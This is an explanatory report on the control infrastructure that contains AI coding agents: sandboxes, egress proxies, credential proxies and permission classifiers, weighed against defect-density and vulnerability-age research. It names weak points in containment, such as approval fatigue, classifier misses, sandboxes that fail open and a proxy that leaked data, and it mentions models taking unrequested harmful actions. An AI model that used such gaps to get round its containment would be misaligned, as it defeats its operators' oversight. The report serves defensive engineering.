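# Small auditable code or battle-tested code for containing AI agents

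## What enforces the limits on an AI agent, and what exactly is being compared?

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it run commands, edit files and use a network. The model only produces text. An ordinary program called the harness reads that text, runs the commands in it and returns the results to the model. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex often work this way on a programmer's own computer, where an unrestricted command can do anything the programmer can, including reading private keys, deleting a folder or sending a file to a stranger.

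Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* divides the dangers into misuse by the user, harmful actions the model takes without being asked, and attacks from outside. Outside attacks include prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in a web page or file that the agent will read. Training makes a model harder to mislead, but some attacks still succeed. On one benchmark, attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 about 0.1% of the time with a single attempt and 5–6% of the time when they could adapt over 100 attempts. Operators therefore also set limits outside the model.

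The software that enforces an AI agent's limits is its control infrastructure. Some of it is custom code, which an operator wrote for its own system and few others have used or examined. The rest is established, or "battle-tested", code, which many people have used, attacked and repaired for years. Where either could do the same job, the question is which is less likely to contain a vulnerability, a defect that lets someone break a security rule.

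### One command and the layers that can stop it

Suppose an agent proposes one command line that downloads the libraries a project needs, runs its tests and pushes the result to GitHub, the website that hosts the project's code.

The harness checks permission before anything runs. It compares the command's text with a set of rules and, if no rule settles the matter, refers the decision to a person or a second model. OpenAI (2026), describing how its own staff use Codex, gives the example of a rule allowing the agent to view proposed code changes on GitHub without asking. This layer depends heavily on attention. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approved roughly 93% of the prompts they saw. The classifier it later added to make some of these decisions misses about 17% of the overreaching actions it should catch. A permission check also examines only the command's wording, and an instruction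 to run the tests doesn't show what the tests will do.

After that, the operating system has to enforce the limits. To open a file or a network connection, a program must send a request, called a system call, to the kernel, the core of the operating system. A sandbox is a restricted environment for running untrusted code, and it works by controlling what those requests can do. On Linux, a tool named bubblewrap makes only the folders the operator chose visible to the command, while seccomp, a filter inside the kernel, blocks system calls the operator has ruled out. Apple's Seatbelt does a similar job on macOS. Programs that the command starts inherit the same limits, as OpenAI's *Sandbox* explains for Codex, so the test runner gains no extra access by launching a helper.

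Some operators add a larger enclosure. A container has its own view of files and processes but shares the host's kernel, so a flaw in that kernel can let a program escape the container. A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own kernel, and a program called a hypervisor isolates it from the host. gVisor, an open-source system from Google, falls between the two. It handles most of a container's system calls in a separate program, so fewer reach the host's kernel.

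When the command tries to download its libraries, the traffic must pass through the egress proxy, a program that handles all outgoing connections. The proxy compares each destination with an allowlist set by the operator and refuses any that are not on it. Anthropic says the only route from Claude Code's sandbox to the internet is a socket that leads to a proxy outside the sandbox. It also says this built-in proxy checks the requested hostname but does not decrypt traffic, so the proxy cannot inspect what a connection carries. Codex has a comparable proxy, and OpenAI's *Permissions* warns that its domain rules restrict where traffic goes but do not establish that a permitted destination is trustworthy.

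The push to GitHub needs a credential. Any code in the sandbox can read a credential stored there, so several designs keep it elsewhere. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes a proxy that accepts a limited credential made for this purpose from inside the sandbox, runs checks such as whether the push goes to the agreed branch, and only then attaches the real token. For its hosted agents, Anthropic keeps some tokens in a vault, and a dedicated proxy fetches them when the agent calls an outside service, according to *Scaling Managed Agents*. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* recommends much the same to developers. Codex's cloud version instead makes secrets available only while the environment is being prepared and deletes them before the agent starts work, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*.

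### The reference monitor and the trusted computing base

The theory behind these layers dates back to Anderson (1972). *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* examined how the US Air Force could let people with different security clearances share one computer. Existing defences kept outsiders away, but Anderson's panel worried about a malicious user who was already allowed to run programs on the machine. An AI agent is in a similar position. The panel proposed a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to reach another program, a piece of data or a device against a list of authorised operations. One can picture the list as a table, with users and programs down the side, files and devices along the top, and entries such as "read" or "write" in the cells.

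Anderson set three requirements for the hardware and software that put this idea into practice:

- It must be tamper-proof, since a program that can alter the mechanism can switch it off.
- The system must always invoke it.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Otherwise nobody has grounds for certifying that the checks work in every case.

Anderson reasoned that if some programs are exempt from the requirement that checks always happen, those programs become part of the security apparatus and have to meet the same standard. Later writers called the whole set the trusted computing base, meaning all the code that must work correctly for a security guarantee to hold.

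The trusted computing base, meaning all the code that must work correctly for the limits to hold, is often much larger than the component that does the checking. According to Anthropic's current documentation, Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands. The agent's built-in tools for reading and editing files run outside it and follow permission rules instead, so a user who wants to keep the agent away from a file relies on the code behind those rules as well as on the sandbox. Anthropic notes that running the whole Claude Code process in a container or virtual machine closes that gap. Bubblewrap only sets up restrictions that the Linux kernel then enforces, so the trusted computing base includes the kernel even though Bubblewrap itself is small.

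Anderson's example of failure was GCOS III, the operating system of a commercial Honeywell computer. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but suspended that check while most of the operating system ran. If the operating system itself counted as the checking mechanism, its 200,000–300,000 instructions made it far too big to analyse. Anderson extended the criticism to every other commercial system of the day. The "tiger teams" that tried to break into such systems had always succeeded, but the panel argued that even a failed attempt would have left a system's security unknown.

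Three years later, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* listed eight design principles. The first is economy of mechanism, which means keeping the design as simple and small as possible. The paper stresses this for protection software because ordinary use doesn't reveal its most important errors. Users notice and report most bugs, but they don't notice an error that opens an unwanted path to a file, because they don't normally try to reach files they have no right to. Such errors are found only through methods like line-by-line inspection, which is feasible only when there are few lines. This is a reason not to treat long use as evidence of security. It applies less to code that has withstood long attack, since attackers look for exactly the paths that ordinary users never try.

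Other principles on the list favor different choices. Open design means that a mechanism should not depend on secrecy, so that many reviewers can examine it. A widely used open-source tool is more likely to attract those reviewers than one company's private proxy. Least common mechanism means that users should share as little machinery as possible, because shared machinery must satisfy every user. Saltzer and Schroeder offered all eight principles as warnings, not absolute rules.

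Current products differ on their principle of fail-safe defaults, under which the normal state is no access. According to OpenAI, Codex refuses to run a command if macOS cannot enforce the chosen policy. If Claude Code's sandbox cannot start, Claude Code by default runs commands without it, though Anthropic provides a setting that makes it exit instead. An operator who overlooked that setting could lose the sandbox without any bug in its code. That would be a misconfiguration, a failure in how someone set up or connected sound components, and neither small size nor long use protects against it.

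### What current products are made of

Anthropic has described how it isolates three of its products. One of them, the chat service claude.ai, runs code on the company's servers in a gVisor container, with a disk that lasts only for the session. Anthropic reasoned that capable attackers had been testing gVisor and seccomp since long before agents existed, so it spent its review effort on the newer pieces it had built around them.

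Claude Code combines Seatbelt or bubblewrap with Anthropic's own proxy and an open-source runtime that connects them. The sandbox cut permission prompts by 84%. As of October 2026, it was off by default and worked on Windows only inside Microsoft's Linux subsystem.

Claude Cowork serves office workers, few of whom could judge a shell command, so Anthropic gave it a full virtual machine. Apple or Microsoft supplies the hypervisor, depending on the platform. In the original design, the virtual machine could access only two folders on the host, the one the user selected and a configuration folder, and credentials stayed in the host's keychain. The agent's control loop also ran inside the virtual machine at first. Anthropic later moved it out because any failure at startup made the whole product unusable, and left only code execution inside. The custom parts are again proxies. One passes requests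 to Anthropic's service only if they carry the token issued to that virtual machine. Anthropic added this check after its earlier allowlist proxy let data out.

OpenAI's Codex uses many of the same established parts: Seatbelt on macOS, and bubblewrap with seccomp on Linux, where another kernel feature, Landlock, serves as a fallback. Because two competitors depend on the same few components, more people have reason to examine them, and a flaw in one would affect both companies' customers.

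Sandboxing Codex was harder on Windows because none of the existing tools fitted, as the OpenAI engineer Wiesen explains in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*. AppContainer suits applications whose needs are known in advance, and a coding agent's are not. Windows Sandbox opens a disposable desktop without access to the user's real files and tools, and Home editions of Windows lack it. Labelling the project folder as low-trust would have let every low-trust program on the machine write there. So OpenAI built its own sandbox from standard Windows features. The first version needed no administrator rights, but programs could ignore its network limits. Its replacement creates dedicated user accounts for the agent's commands, so that the Windows firewall can block all network access for one of those accounts.

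A supplier's code may already be replacing that custom work. In June 2026, Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) announced an early preview of MXC, a layer that applies a developer's policy through Windows' own isolation features, and named OpenAI as a partner. Microsoft published the source code under an open licence (Holmwood, *MXC Internals*, 2026). Code-change notes from September, mirrored on the site Navigara, show OpenAI building MXC into Codex. Although MXC has a large company behind it, it was not yet established in September, because it was too new for many people to have attacked it.

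### Size and exposure

"Small and auditable" refers to how much code there is to read, and "battle-tested" to how much use, attack and repair it has been through. These are separate properties, and all four combinations of them occur in the control infrastructure of agents.

| | Little exposure | Long exposure |
|---|---|---|
| **Small** | Codex's command runner for Windows, a new program whose only job is to start a command with restricted rights | Bubblewrap, a compact tool that Linux desktop software has relied on for years |
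| **Large** | Codex's Windows sandbox as a whole: several programs, extra user accounts, firewall rules and a setup step that needs administrator rights | The Linux kernel |

The Windows sandbox is large only in relative terms, since it is tiny compared with a kernel. But Wiesen concedes that it is "not a particularly simple system", and it lacks the kernel's history. There is little to dispute where a small, established component will do the job. The dispute is over whether to rely on small code with no track record or large code with a long one. Auditable code also may not have been audited, since a program that three people could read in an afternoon may have been read only by its author.

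Operators rarely have to choose between small auditable code and battle-tested code for a whole system. In Claude Code's sandbox, bubblewrap forces traffic towards the proxy, which decides what to let through. A hole in bubblewrap would let traffic bypass the proxy, and a mistake in the proxy's comparison would let the wrong traffic through even if bubblewrap worked perfectly. Some parts leave no choice. Anthropic had to write its own rule about which token belongs to which Cowork session, because no off-the-shelf product comes with one. For a plain allowlist proxy, an operator can either write a short program or configure an existing one such as Squid, a general-purpose proxy that dates from the 1990s.

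The best argument for the short program is that a few people can read all of it. It also has a small attack surface (the part of a program that untrusted input can reach), whereas an established tool usually includes features that the operator never wanted and an attacker might use. Defenders of small code can also cite Anderson to argue that if failed attacks leave a system's security unknown, a long record of them is weaker assurance than it looks.

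The argument for established code is that strangers trying to break a program can find mistakes its developers miss, because developers reviewing their own work tend to share the assumptions that produced the mistakes. Anthropic writes that hypervisors, system-call filters and container runtimes "have survived more adversarial attention than anything you'll build", and reports that across its three products the standard components held while its own work around them showed flaws. This is one company's experience, and the two kinds of component had different tasks. A hypervisor has to keep two systems apart. The custom proxy that failed had to tell legitimate from illegitimate traffic to the same address, which is a newer problem and probably harder to specify. Some of the difference may therefore come from the task rather than the age of the code.

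## How many flaws should be expected in small code and in large code?

Engineers compare programs of different sizes by defect density, the number of defects per thousand lines of code. At equal density, a proxy of 2,000 lines would contain 1/150 as many defects as a tool of 300,000. But published densities range from nearly zero to 50, both because some code is better and because people count different things.

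### What people count

A defect rate depends on what counts as a defect, how one measures size and how long one keeps counting, as the textbook chapter at InformIT points out. Timing alone can change the figure more than fiftyfold. In *Algorithm-driven Development*, Jawish, Evrard and colleagues (2026) measured 22,444 lines of code from a team at the software company Dassault Systèmes. Testers found 4.90 defects per thousand lines. After release the figure was 0.089 per thousand, or two defects in total. Neither number is a good benchmark, because the company was trying out its own development method. The count of two could also mean either that the code was nearly clean or that users noticed few of its defects.

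Definitions of a defect vary as well. *Incubation and Beyond* (2025), a study of Apache open-source projects, counts all confirmed bugs, including complaints about usability and speed. A security count includes only vulnerabilities, and someone has to judge which defects qualify. In November 2026 an Anthropic scanning service sent 45 reported vulnerabilities to the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data over networks. They accepted five as vulnerabilities and classed 36 as ordinary bugs, according to *curl on OSS-Scanner*, by lead developer Stenberg. The project had also tightened its criteria for low-severity vulnerabilities, so its count could fall even if the code didn't change.

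Automated counts can miss many flaws. Coverity Scan, a service that searches source code for suspicious patterns without running it, reported 0.00 defects per thousand lines for a 2024 version of curl. Yet Stenberg and the other maintainers confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in curl during 2026. Some may be newer than the version that Coverity analysed, but many were probably already in it. According to curl's *Project status dashboard*, half of the vulnerabilities known by January 2026 had been in the code for almost six years or longer. The dashboard also gave the latest release at that time a flaw density of zero, but only because nobody had yet reported a flaw in it.

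Some researchers object to measuring defects per line of code. Jones (2021), in *Software Quality Metrics*, calls this practice "very hazardous" and prefers function points, which measure what the software does for its users. In *Software Defect Origins and Removal Methods*, Jones puts the average for US projects around 2012 at 5.00 defects per function point. Only 1.75 of those were in the code, while requirements and design accounted for 2.25. A short program can therefore have no coding errors and still implement a bad rule. This was apparently the problem with Anthropic's first proxy for Cowork, which checked only destinations. *Learning from Past Mistakes* (2026), a study of 19 developers at one company, measures defects per task instead. It reports a fall from 0.42 to 0.34 after developers began to receive regular feedback, and warns against comparing such figures between organisations.

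### Where the familiar ranges come from

The most commonly quoted range is 1–25 errors per thousand lines of delivered code. It comes from the 2004 edition of Steve McConnell's programming handbook *Code Complete*, in a passage reproduced in yegor256's lecture slides, *Defects Density*. McConnell describes the range as "industry average experience" and adds that projects with ten times as many errors tend not to report them. A range of 15–50 is also attributed to McConnell, for example in amartester's 2007 blog post *Bugs per lines of code*, and probably comes from the first edition. Both versions give the same figures for Microsoft, from a 1992 source: 10–20 defects per thousand lines during in-house testing and 0.5 in the released product.

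Academic estimates mostly fall within the lower range. In 1997 Hatton put the average at 6 faults per thousand lines and the best case at 0.5–1. Mohagheghi and colleagues reported 1–3 in 2004, and in 2012 Shah and colleagues found a mean of 7.47 across 109 projects. All of these estimates are for code that people wrote without AI.

*DCI* (2026), a proposed index of how far to trust open-source packages, still uses the old mean of 7.47 defects per thousand lines and an upper bound of 27 from the same literature. It divides the defect rate by 27 for vulnerabilities, ordinary bugs and untidy code alike. A package with one vulnerability per thousand lines, which is a high rate for vulnerabilities, would therefore score 0.96 out of 1 for security.

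Flaw rates can differ widely between programming languages. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that Google's Android has historically had about one memory-safety vulnerability, an error that lets a program read or overwrite memory it shouldn't touch, per thousand lines of C and C++. For Rust, a language designed to prevent these errors, the estimate is 0.2 per *million* lines. That estimate is based on a single flaw in about 5 million lines, which Google caught before release. The Rust code is also much younger than most of the C, but age alone is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

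An operator writing a new proxy can choose Rust or another memory-safe language, while an established tool is often written in C. But memory safety prevents only one class of mistake, and it would not stop a proxy from comparing hostnames incorrectly. Stenberg estimates that a memory-safe language would have prevented 14 of curl's 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, or 17%.

### Vulnerabilities in cryptographic libraries

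Programmers are often told never to write their own encryption code. *You Really Shouldn't Roll Your Own Crypto* (Blessing, Specter and Weitzner, 2021) looks for evidence for this advice in eight open-source libraries written in C or C++. It covers 312 CVEs, entries in the public register of known vulnerabilities, from 2010 to 2020. Nearly half concerned OpenSSL, the most widely used of the eight.

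To estimate density, they divided the number of vulnerabilities that a series of releases had introduced by the net number of lines added. Few projects record which release introduced a flaw, so they could do this for only two libraries and two other systems:

| System | Vulnerabilities per thousand lines added | Average complexity |
|---|---|---|
| OpenSSL | 1.19 | 6.5 |
| NSS, Mozilla's cryptographic library | 0.45 | 4.7 |
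| Ubuntu Linux | 0.40 | 4.3 |
| Wireshark, a network analyser | 0.29 | 2.9 |

The complexity figure is the number of independent paths through the code, averaged over its files. The four systems fall in the same order on both measures, which fits the maxim that complexity is the enemy of security, though four systems is a very small sample. Blessing and colleagues conclude that cryptographic software has up to three times the vulnerability rate of other software. The threefold difference is between OpenSSL and Ubuntu, while NSS's rate was barely higher than Ubuntu's.

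Their evidence on size alone is weaker than it looks. They report a "strong" correlation of 0.8 between lines added and vulnerabilities introduced across four OpenSSL releases, but the figures printed in the paper give a rank correlation of 0.4. With only four releases, a correlation of at least 0.8 would occur by chance one time in six. The version published three years later, *Cryptography in the Wild* (2024), claims "a correlation" and drops the word "strong" from its abstract.

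Most of the flaws had little to do with cryptography. In the 2021 paper, 27.2% were cryptographic and 37.2% were memory management errors. Among the most severe flaws, the cryptographic share was between 4% and 11%, depending on the scoring system. In the 2024 version, 27.5% of flaws came from cryptographic design and implementation, and a further 19.4% were side channels, which leak secrets through clues such as timing. Avoiding side channels also takes specialist knowledge, so mistakes in specialist work may account for nearly half of the total.

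The 2021 paper compares established libraries with one another and with other established software. Despite its title, it includes no home-made library. The problems it identifies in the established libraries are complexity and size, which supports using a small component at least as well as it supports using a famous one. The advice in the title also assumes that a newcomer would make more mistakes per line than the developers of OpenSSL, which is plausible but not something the paper measures.

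The study gives a good reason not to compare custom and established code by counting entries in a vulnerability register. LibreSSL and BoringSSL are copies of OpenSSL that other teams have maintained separately since 2014. Up to 2020, the register listed six vulnerabilities for LibreSSL and one for BoringSSL, against 153 for OpenSSL. Blessing and colleagues searched the projects' code and mailing lists and found that at least 44 of OpenSSL's flaws had also affected LibreSSL and 35 had affected BoringSSL. A company's private proxy will normally have no entries, however many flaws it has.

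### How many Linux flaws would a small kernel have removed?

In an operating system, the amount of code that runs with full power over the machine matters more than the total amount. Linux had about 26 million lines in 2018, and the kernel's drivers, file systems and network code all run with that power. A microkernel keeps only the most basic functions privileged and runs the rest as separate, restricted programs. The seL4 microkernel has about 9,000 lines, few enough for formal verification, a machine-checked mathematical proof that code meets a written specification.

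In *The Jury Is In*, Biggs, Lee and Heiser (2018) examined how Linux's worst vulnerabilities would have affected a system built on seL4. The study covered all 115 that had a severity score of 9 or more out of 10 by late 2017. They imagined an operating system with all of Linux's functions on top of seL4, running one security-critical application that needed a network, storage and a display. Two authors independently judged how each flaw would affect that application, and the third settled their disagreements. Three flaws could not be classified for lack of information.

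| Effect of the microkernel design | Flaws | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The application is safe | 33 | 29% |
| The application is safe if the kernel is also formally verified | 12 | 11% |
| The attacker can only disable one service | 19 | 17% |
| The attacker can still read or alter data through one service | 43 | 38% |
| No improvement | 5 | 4% |

One flaw in the largest group let an attacker read every file on the disk. With a microkernel, the attacker would still control the file system, but any data that an application had encrypted would stay secret. One of the five flaws that stayed critical was in a touchscreen driver. The driver needed access to a part of the phone that an attacker could use to replace the software that runs before the kernel starts.

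Biggs and colleagues conclude that 96% of the flaws would no longer be critical. That figure is best read as an upper estimate, because it compares flaws found in a real system with a system nobody had built, whose new drivers and services would have had flaws of their own. It also assumes an application that distrusts every service it uses, and Biggs and colleagues concede that most existing programs don't. Severity scores are higher for flaws that attackers can exploit remotely, whereas an AI agent already runs commands on the machine, so the sample may omit many of the local flaws that matter most to a sandbox. Heiser, a co-author who also helped create seL4, calls using Linux in security-critical systems "at best grossly negligent" in a blog post reprinted in Cog Systems' *Microkernels Really Do Improve Security* (2018), which goes well beyond what the study can support.

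The redesign would keep the drivers and file systems but take away their power over everything else, which would shrink the trusted computing base without shrinking the software. An operator can get part of that benefit from established components by putting gVisor or a virtual machine between the agent and the host's kernel.

### Unused features and Log4Shell

Any given operator leaves much of a general-purpose tool unused. In January 2026 curl supported 29 protocols and 273 command-line options, and a program that only fetches web pages needs very few of them. An unused feature does no harm if outsiders can't reach it, but they could reach the one behind Log4Shell.

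Log4j is a logging library for Java programs. It could replace certain expressions in a log message with values it looked up elsewhere, even on another computer. Few programs needed this feature, but it had been on by default since 2013. Log messages routinely include text from strangers, such as a name typed into a login form, and such text could make a server fetch and run an attacker's code. This danger became public only in December 2021, after eight years of very wide use. The flaw received the maximum severity score of 10. The first fix was incomplete, and the maintainers then removed lookups from log messages altogether. A small logger written for one program would almost certainly have lacked the feature.

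LibreSSL and BoringSSL, which began as copies of OpenSSL, allow a rough estimate of how many flaws unused code adds. Blessing and colleagues identified 59 vulnerabilities that were already in OpenSSL when the teams copied it but came to light later. LibreSSL's team deleted 22% of the code and avoided 25% of these flaws. BoringSSL's team deleted 70% and avoided 41%. The paper describes this as a linear relationship, but BoringSSL's figures imply that the deleted code had only about a third as many known flaws per line as the code that remained. The deleted features may have been simpler, or fewer people may have examined them.

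### A worked example

The following calculation is an illustration, with assumed sizes and reachable shares. It compares a custom proxy of 2,000 lines with an established tool of 300,000, slightly more than OpenSSL had in 2014. The number of defects that an attacker might reach is

thousands of lines × defects per thousand lines × share of the code that untrusted input can reach.

All of the proxy's code handles the agent's traffic, so its reachable share is 100%. The starting flaw density is 7.47 for the proxy, which is Shah's mean, and 0.5 for the tool, which is Microsoft's figure for released products.

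| Proxy's density | Tool's density | Reachable share of tool | Reachable defects in proxy | Reachable defects in tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.47 | 7.47 | 10% | 15 | 224 |
| 7.47 | 0.5 | 10% | 15 | 15 |
| 7.47 | 0.5 | 2% | 15 | 3 |
| 7.47 | 0.5 | 50% | 15 | 75 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 10% | 2 | 15 |
| 25 | 0.5 | 10% | 50 | 15 |

The tool is 150 times as long, so the product of its flaw density and reachable share must be 150 times lower for it to have equally few reachable flaws. A density 15 times lower and a reachable share 10 times lower almost exactly offset the extra length, so small changes in either assumption determine which code has fewer reachable flaws.

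Using vulnerability densities changes the answer again. Suppose the proxy has as many vulnerabilities per thousand lines as OpenSSL (1.19), and the tool has as many as Wireshark (0.29). If 10% of the tool is reachable, the proxy has 2.4 expected vulnerabilities and the tool has 8.7 in its reachable code. The tool has fewer than the proxy only if less than about 2.7% of it is reachable. But these densities include flaws that developers have since fixed, so they overstate how many remain in an old tool.

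An attacker needs only one vulnerability. If we also assume that one reachable defect in a hundred is a vulnerability and that vulnerabilities occur independently, the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−n), where n is the expected number of vulnerabilities. That chance is 14% with 15 reachable defects, 3% with 3 and 53% with 75.

Averages are also a poor guide to any single short program. O'Reilly's *Typical Errors*, a chapter of *Code Complete*, warns against assuming that defects are spread evenly, and cites an IBM system in which 31 of 425 classes, or units of code, were error-prone. The 2,000 lines are rarely the whole program, since a short proxy usually imports libraries to interpret web requests and handle encryption. If those libraries added 30,000 reachable lines at a density of 0.5 defects per 1,000 lines, they would add 15 defects to the proxy's own 15.

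### Why a count says little about severity

A count of vulnerabilities does not measure their severity. Even Log4Shell would add only one to the total. Of the 176 vulnerabilities that curl had published by late January 2026, its maintainers rated two critical, 40 high, 81 medium and 53 low. In October they prepared a release that fixed 22 more. Twenty-one of these could have waited, but the maintainers brought the release forward because of the only one they rated high, as Stenberg (2026) explains in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*.

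The severity of a flaw in control infrastructure depends on what the faulty code was supposed to enforce. If an egress proxy crashes and all connections stop, the agent loses network access but the limit holds. A bug that makes the proxy accept a hostname it should refuse is more serious, because the agent can then reach a host outside the allowlist. A short custom proxy consists largely of code that enforces such limits, so a high proportion of its bugs may be serious. A large tool has many more places for harmless bugs, but if it is written in C, a memory error in an unrelated feature can let an attacker take over the whole process, including the allowlist check.

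## Does code become safer with age and use?

A large established tool can be as safe as a small custom proxy only if it has far fewer flaws per line. People who recommend battle-tested code expect this of older code because users and attackers run into flaws and developers fix them, so fewer remain each year.

As people use code, they tend to find and fix the easiest flaws first. A flaw with a 50% chance of being found each year has about a one in a thousand chance of going unnoticed for ten years. If the yearly chance is 2%, that rises to 82%. Old code may therefore have few flaws, but the remaining ones are those that past searchers were bad at finding. Long use is good evidence of safety only if past users and attackers would have found the flaws that matter now. An AI agent may try things they never did, and AI tools have already found bugs that people missed for decades.

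### Twenty-two years of OpenBSD

Some people doubt that code has fewer flaws left to find as it ages. Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, looked for a decline in the rate at which people found vulnerabilities in several operating systems, and could not rule out that the rate stayed constant for years.

Ozment and Schechter replied in *Milk or Wine* (2006) with a study of OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers have long put security first. They covered 15 versions released over seven and a half years from May 1998, and traced 140 vulnerabilities to the version that introduced them. Of these, 87 (62%) were in the first version studied. Reports of these original flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second. Using a statistical model of how failures become less frequent, they estimated that people had found about 68% of the original flaws by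 the end. The decline was slow, since half of the reported original flaws took more than 2.6 years to find.

So a fixed body of code did improve, but the same data provide little evidence that old lines were safer than new ones. Lines unchanged since the first version made up 61% of the final code and contained almost the same share of the vulnerabilities. Within four years of release, people had found 5.8 flaws per million lines in the first version and about 6.2 per million in the code that the next seven releases added. The second figure is probably too low, because the count of new lines includes old files that developers only renamed.

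The second release had the most flaws per line. Five of its 14 flaws were in two new security components, the OpenSSL library and a program for exchanging encryption keys. Ozment and Schechter suspect that flaw hunters paid these components extra attention. An operator's home-made sandbox is also new security code, but it may get little outside scrutiny until someone wants to break it.

OpenBSD is a favourable case. Its developers had carried out an extensive audit before the study began, and Ozment and Schechter chose it partly because a failure to improve even there would have been a bad sign for other projects. Shi, Zou and colleagues later extended the OpenBSD data to 2020 and added nine years of Firefox data in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?* The density of known vulnerabilities fell in both. The density in newly added code rose and fell without a clear trend,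 so it is not clear that the developers had learned to write safer code. Half of OpenBSD's flaws lasted more than 477 days, and a tenth lasted more than seven years. Some of the overall fall is an illusion because people have had less time to find the flaws in recent releases, as Shi and colleagues partly acknowledge.

### How long vulnerabilities stay in the code

*How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues, 2022) studied 5,914 vulnerabilities in 11 open-source projects written mainly in C or C++. It estimated when each one entered the code by averaging the dates when developers had last edited the lines that the fix changed, or the lines next to those it added. The estimate for a single vulnerability can be wrong by years, but across 1,171 vulnerabilities whose origin was already known, the average estimated lifetime was only 117 days too long.

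The average vulnerability had been in the code for about four years. The average was about two years for Chromium, the code base of Google's Chrome browser, seven for OpenSSL and almost nine for Tcpdump, a tool for inspecting network traffic. *Open Source, Open Threats?* (2025) reports average lifespans of 847 to 1,473 days, or about two to four years, for vulnerabilities in collections of open-source packages.

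Flaw lifetimes closely followed an exponential distribution, as expected if a flaw had the same chance of discovery every year. On that model, a flaw that has survived five years is as likely to be found in the next year as a new one.

The average lifetime of the flaws fixed each year in these projects has been rising by about 43 days a year. Alexopoulos and colleagues think the flaws are probably aging along with the code, with developers adding new ones at least as fast as they remove old ones. If the projects were instead maturing, with developers adding few new flaws and working through a backlog of old ones, the shape of the distribution of lifetimes should have changed, and it didn't.

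More hopefully, Alexopoulos and colleagues found that vulnerable lines tend to be younger than the average line, and that in Chromium the gap has widened. This could mean that some old parts have matured to the point where people no longer find vulnerabilities in them, or that nobody looks there. They doubt the second explanation, but they did not measure where people search.

Their case study of fuzzing is a reason for caution. Fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of generated inputs to see what breaks, became common in open-source projects around 2016 but had no visible effect on the lifetimes of Linux vulnerabilities. In the kernel's USB drivers, one researcher reported a batch of flaws in 2017 and another batch in 2019. Another team then used a different tool and found more, in kernel versions that others had already fuzzed extensively.

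### How much safer is five-year-old code?

Google (2024) used these lifetimes to estimate how vulnerability density falls as code ages. If flaws disappear exponentially and last L years on average, code that is t years old should have a vulnerability density e^(t/L) times lower than new code. For five-year-old code, the density is 3.4 times lower using the average lifetime from Alexopoulos and colleagues, and 7.4 times lower using the shorter lifetimes that Google observed in Android and Chromium. Google calculated these ratios from the lifetimes and did not directly count flaws in old and new code.

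The same formula gives very different results for different projects:

| Code | Average lifetime of a flaw | Density after 5 years | Density after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Android and Chromium, Google's figure | 2.5 years | 7.4 times lower | 55 times lower |
| All 11 projects | 4.1 years | 3.4 times lower | 11 times lower |
| Linux kernel | 4.7 years | 2.9 times lower | 8 times lower |
| OpenSSL | 7.1 years | 2.0 times lower | 4 times lower |
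| Tcpdump | 8.7 years | 1.8 times lower | 3 times lower |

In the earlier example of a 2,000-line proxy and a 300,000-line tool, an attacker could reach a tenth of the tool, so the tool needed a density 15 times lower than the proxy's to break even. If both started with the same density and the tool gained no new code, the tool would take about 7 years to reach that density at Android's rate, 11 at the average rate and 19 at OpenSSL's.

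The table probably makes old code look safer than it is. It includes only flaws that people found, and those still hidden would raise the average lifetimes. Age alone also doesn't remove flaws. People have to look for them, so a private proxy that has run for five years without anyone attacking or reviewing it may have improved very little.

Android provides a practical test of the theory. About half of its memory-safety bugs were less than a year old, according to Google's *Rust in the Android platform* (2021), so the company decided to leave most of its old C and C++ in place and write more of its new code in memory-safe languages. If old flaws run out, the total number of memory-safety errors should fall even while most of the code remains unsafe. The number did fall, and these errors' share of Android's vulnerabilities dropped from 76% in 2019 to 24% in 2024. Vander Stoep reports that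 the share went below 20% in 2025. Google was also hardening its older code during these years, so ageing doesn't explain the whole decline.

### What this means for a new proxy in Rust

For memory errors, the choice of language matters much more than age. At the rate flaws decline as Android code ages, it would take about 17 years to match the thousandfold reduction in flaws per line that Google estimates for Rust. An operator who writes a new proxy in Rust can have that reduction from the first day.

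Other mistakes accounted for more than 80% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2025, and there is only indirect evidence that Rust reduces them. Google's engineers had to withdraw medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ changes of similar size, and many of the same people wrote both. But developers withdraw changes for many reasons, and a mistake in an access rule may not cause any problem that would lead them to withdraw it.

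Such mistakes also don't seem to be found any faster than memory errors. Within the three projects they tested separately, Alexopoulos and colleagues found no significant difference in lifetime between types of vulnerability. So a new Rust proxy should start with very few memory errors, but how quickly errors in its rules disappear will depend on how hard people look for them. This weakens the case for using old C code for enforcement, but the new code still needs review and adversarial testing.

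### Fewer reports and newer code

A falling number of reports can mean that the flaws are running out or that the searchers have lost interest. Ozment and Schechter could not tell these apart, because vulnerability reports don't record how many people looked or for how long. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, found that the number of vulnerability fixes in Mozilla's software and in Apache Tomcat, a web server, rose and fell in proportion to the number of people making them. Clark, Frei and colleagues (2010), in *Familiarity Breeds Contempt*, concluded from a decade of vulnerabilities that circumstances outside a program affect the rate of discovery much more than the program's quality does. They call the time between a release and its first disclosed flaw the honeymoon, and a new custom proxy with a clean record may still be in that period.

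Vulnerability counts can also jump. Android's November 2026 updates fixed more than 200 vulnerabilities (Arghire, 2026, *Android's November 2026 Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities*), while Google's figures for 2024 imply about 150 in the whole year. The two counts may not cover the same components, but Android's code is unlikely to have become that much worse in two years. More searching or broader reporting probably explains a good part of the rise.

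A program's age is also a poor guide to the age of its code. *Vulnerability Abundance* (2026) accepts that mature code improves, but notes that new code keeps adding flaws. Maintenance can add them too. According to *The Secret Life of Software Vulnerabilities*, the developers who introduce vulnerabilities are often busy and doing maintenance work. Google's 2021 argument that old code gets cleaner was about code that developers maintain but no longer actively develop.

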